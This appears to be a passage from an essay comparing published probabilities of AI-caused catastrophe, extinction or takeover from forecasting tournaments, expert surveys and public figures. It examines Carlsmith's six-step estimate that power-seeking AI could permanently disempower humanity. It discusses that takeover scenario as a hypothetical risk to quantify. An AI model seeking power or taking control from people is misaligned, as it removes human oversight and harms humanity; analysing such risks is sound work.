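LEAP's experts provide a rough check. They gave a one-in-four chance that their smaller AI-driven event (50 deaths or $100 billion) would happen by 2031, apparently assuming that it happens by 2050 at all. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of it happening by 2050 gives about 16%. Another panel gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to a far deadlier or equally expensive outcome from only one kind of risk. The second definition also includes intangible harm and damage that builds up over five years, which may explain some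 of the difference. Even so, the results of two careful expert surveys, less than a year apart, don't agree very well.

### Which public figures can be compared

Almost none of the percentages from interviews match these forecasts in both event and deadline. Even the Forecasting Research Institute overlooks this in its launch post for AIRO, which begins by contrasting the experts' 0.3% and 2% with what is described as Amodei's estimate of a "25% chance of human extinction" within the next few decades. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", and he gave no period.

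Christiano's 10% for the next year also can't be compared directly with AIRO's 0.01% for the next 12 months, because his figure is for a takeover, which people might survive, and AIRO's is for the death of a tenth of humanity.

Hubinger's "over 10%" can be compared with the other forecasts in one direction. If AI kills all humans by September 2036, it has also killed at least 10% of them by 2050, so anyone who gives the first event more than 10% must, to be consistent, give the second more than 10% too. AIRO's figure for the second was 6%, and the LEAP experts' was 2%, or 5% if progress is rapid. Hubinger therefore disagrees with them, and the differences in definition and deadline can't explain the gap. His figure is also more than three times what the AI specialists gave in 2022 for extinction over the whole century, although they made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out.

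We can't tell from the disagreement whether he has a considered probability. Plenty of participants in the tournament gave figures above 10% after months of work. His number would be unremarkable coming from a worried specialist, whether the specialist had spent months on it or made it up in ten seconds.

### Whether careful figures are hunches too

Shendruk thinks tournaments don't give the estimates a better basis. She describes the 2022 exercise as "turning a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number", and adds that newer estimates are still hunches. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom she quotes, also think forecasters have no special evidence about extinction by AI, or model of it.

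Some of the tournament's own results support her. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Knowledge of one of these dangers is little help in forecasting another, so part of each estimate may come from a general sense of how fragile the world is. The participants most and least worried about AI also agreed surprisingly well on 45 questions about the next few years. They disagreed about what would happen later, where there was the least evidence. One commenter suspected that the real difference between them was personality.

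Recruiting different people could also have produced a different median. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The short-term results therefore did not reveal which group to believe about 2100.

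So Shendruk is largely right about the grounds. A considered probability of extinction by AI rests on judgement rather than data, even after long discussion. But whether a figure expresses a belief is a separate question, and on that the tournament differs a great deal from a podcast. Its participants knew what event they were forecasting and by when. They wrote down reasons, gave figures for several dates, heard objections for months, and could change their answers. Saeri and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, which says that their values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

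Careful procedure doesn't remove every doubt about the beliefs behind the forecasts. Superforecasters have had enough practice that rounding their forecasts makes them less accurate, but only on questions about world politics. Researchers also don't yet know how much lower superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk would be if stated as odds.

### Considered but wrong

A forecaster can do everything Tetlock asks and still be badly mistaken. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers who sits on the LEAP panel, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

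Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

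Forecasters were still making this mistake a few months before AI solved a Millennium problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of this happening that year, which earns a poor Brier score of 0.9025. He calls AI an anomaly because the techniques that work in every other field seem to fail there, for both human and AI forecasters. AIRO depends on models that share this weakness.

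The misses are less independent than they look in a long list. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. A single bad guess that it wouldn't would make a forecaster wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue. Alexander says that some experts deny there is any special problem with forecasting AI. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output and employment.

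Still, the errors bear on the risk figures, because LEAP's experts said that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely as slow progress. If they underestimated the speed, then by their own reasoning their 2% estimate for a catastrophe by 2050 should be closer to 5%, which is still well below Hubinger's. But underestimating AI's capabilities doesn't mean that they also underestimated its harm to people. In the past two years AI has done far more than they expected, and no such catastrophe has occurred.

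The superforecasters' 2.3% for the mathematical Olympiad was still a considered probability, because they had thought about a definite event with a deadline and believed it was unlikely. A podcast guest who blurts out "10%" might happen to be closer to the truth than any tournament forecast, but that wouldn't make his figure more considered.

### Estimates in writing

A few people have published their own step-by-step estimates outside tournaments, including Christiano in 2023. The best known is in "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", a 2021 report that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote while working for Open Philanthropy. He split the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

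| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan strategically and outdo people at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
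| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the abstract saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Modest adjustments are enough to double a risk estimate within about a year. Raising each of his first five probabilities by 10 percentage points would make the product 12%, and lowering each by 10 points would make it 1.8%. Hardly anyone can tell 40% from 50% when thinking about whether AI systems will permanently take power from humanity, so the total is uncertain by a factor of six or seven.

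Breaking a forecast into a chain of steps that must all happen can also mislead, because it tends to lower the estimate, whereas listing separate causes tends to raise it. Few people like to say 98% about anything in the future, and six steps at a cautious 80% each multiply to only 26%. Someone who believes that catastrophe is nearly certain may therefore arrive at a modest figure just by dividing the story into enough steps.

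Breaking an estimate into steps lets a critic see where she disagrees. Reviewers used Carlsmith's six steps to work out their own probabilities, which ranged from far below 1% to more than 50%. If two people who say "5%" and "60%" on a podcast worked through the steps, they might discover that they agree on when such AI will arrive but disagree about how hard it is to make it safe.

The 2022 revision was less informative than the original because it gave a new total without new figures for the steps. Readers can't tell whether Carlsmith had come to expect powerful AI sooner or had lost confidence in our ability to control it. In a 2023 essay, "Predictable updating about AI risk", he argued that people who expect to feel more worried once they see advanced AI up close should be more worried already. The rules of probability support him, since someone who thinks she is equally likely to hold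 a credence of 5% or 15% next year, depending on what she learns, should hold a credence of 10% today.
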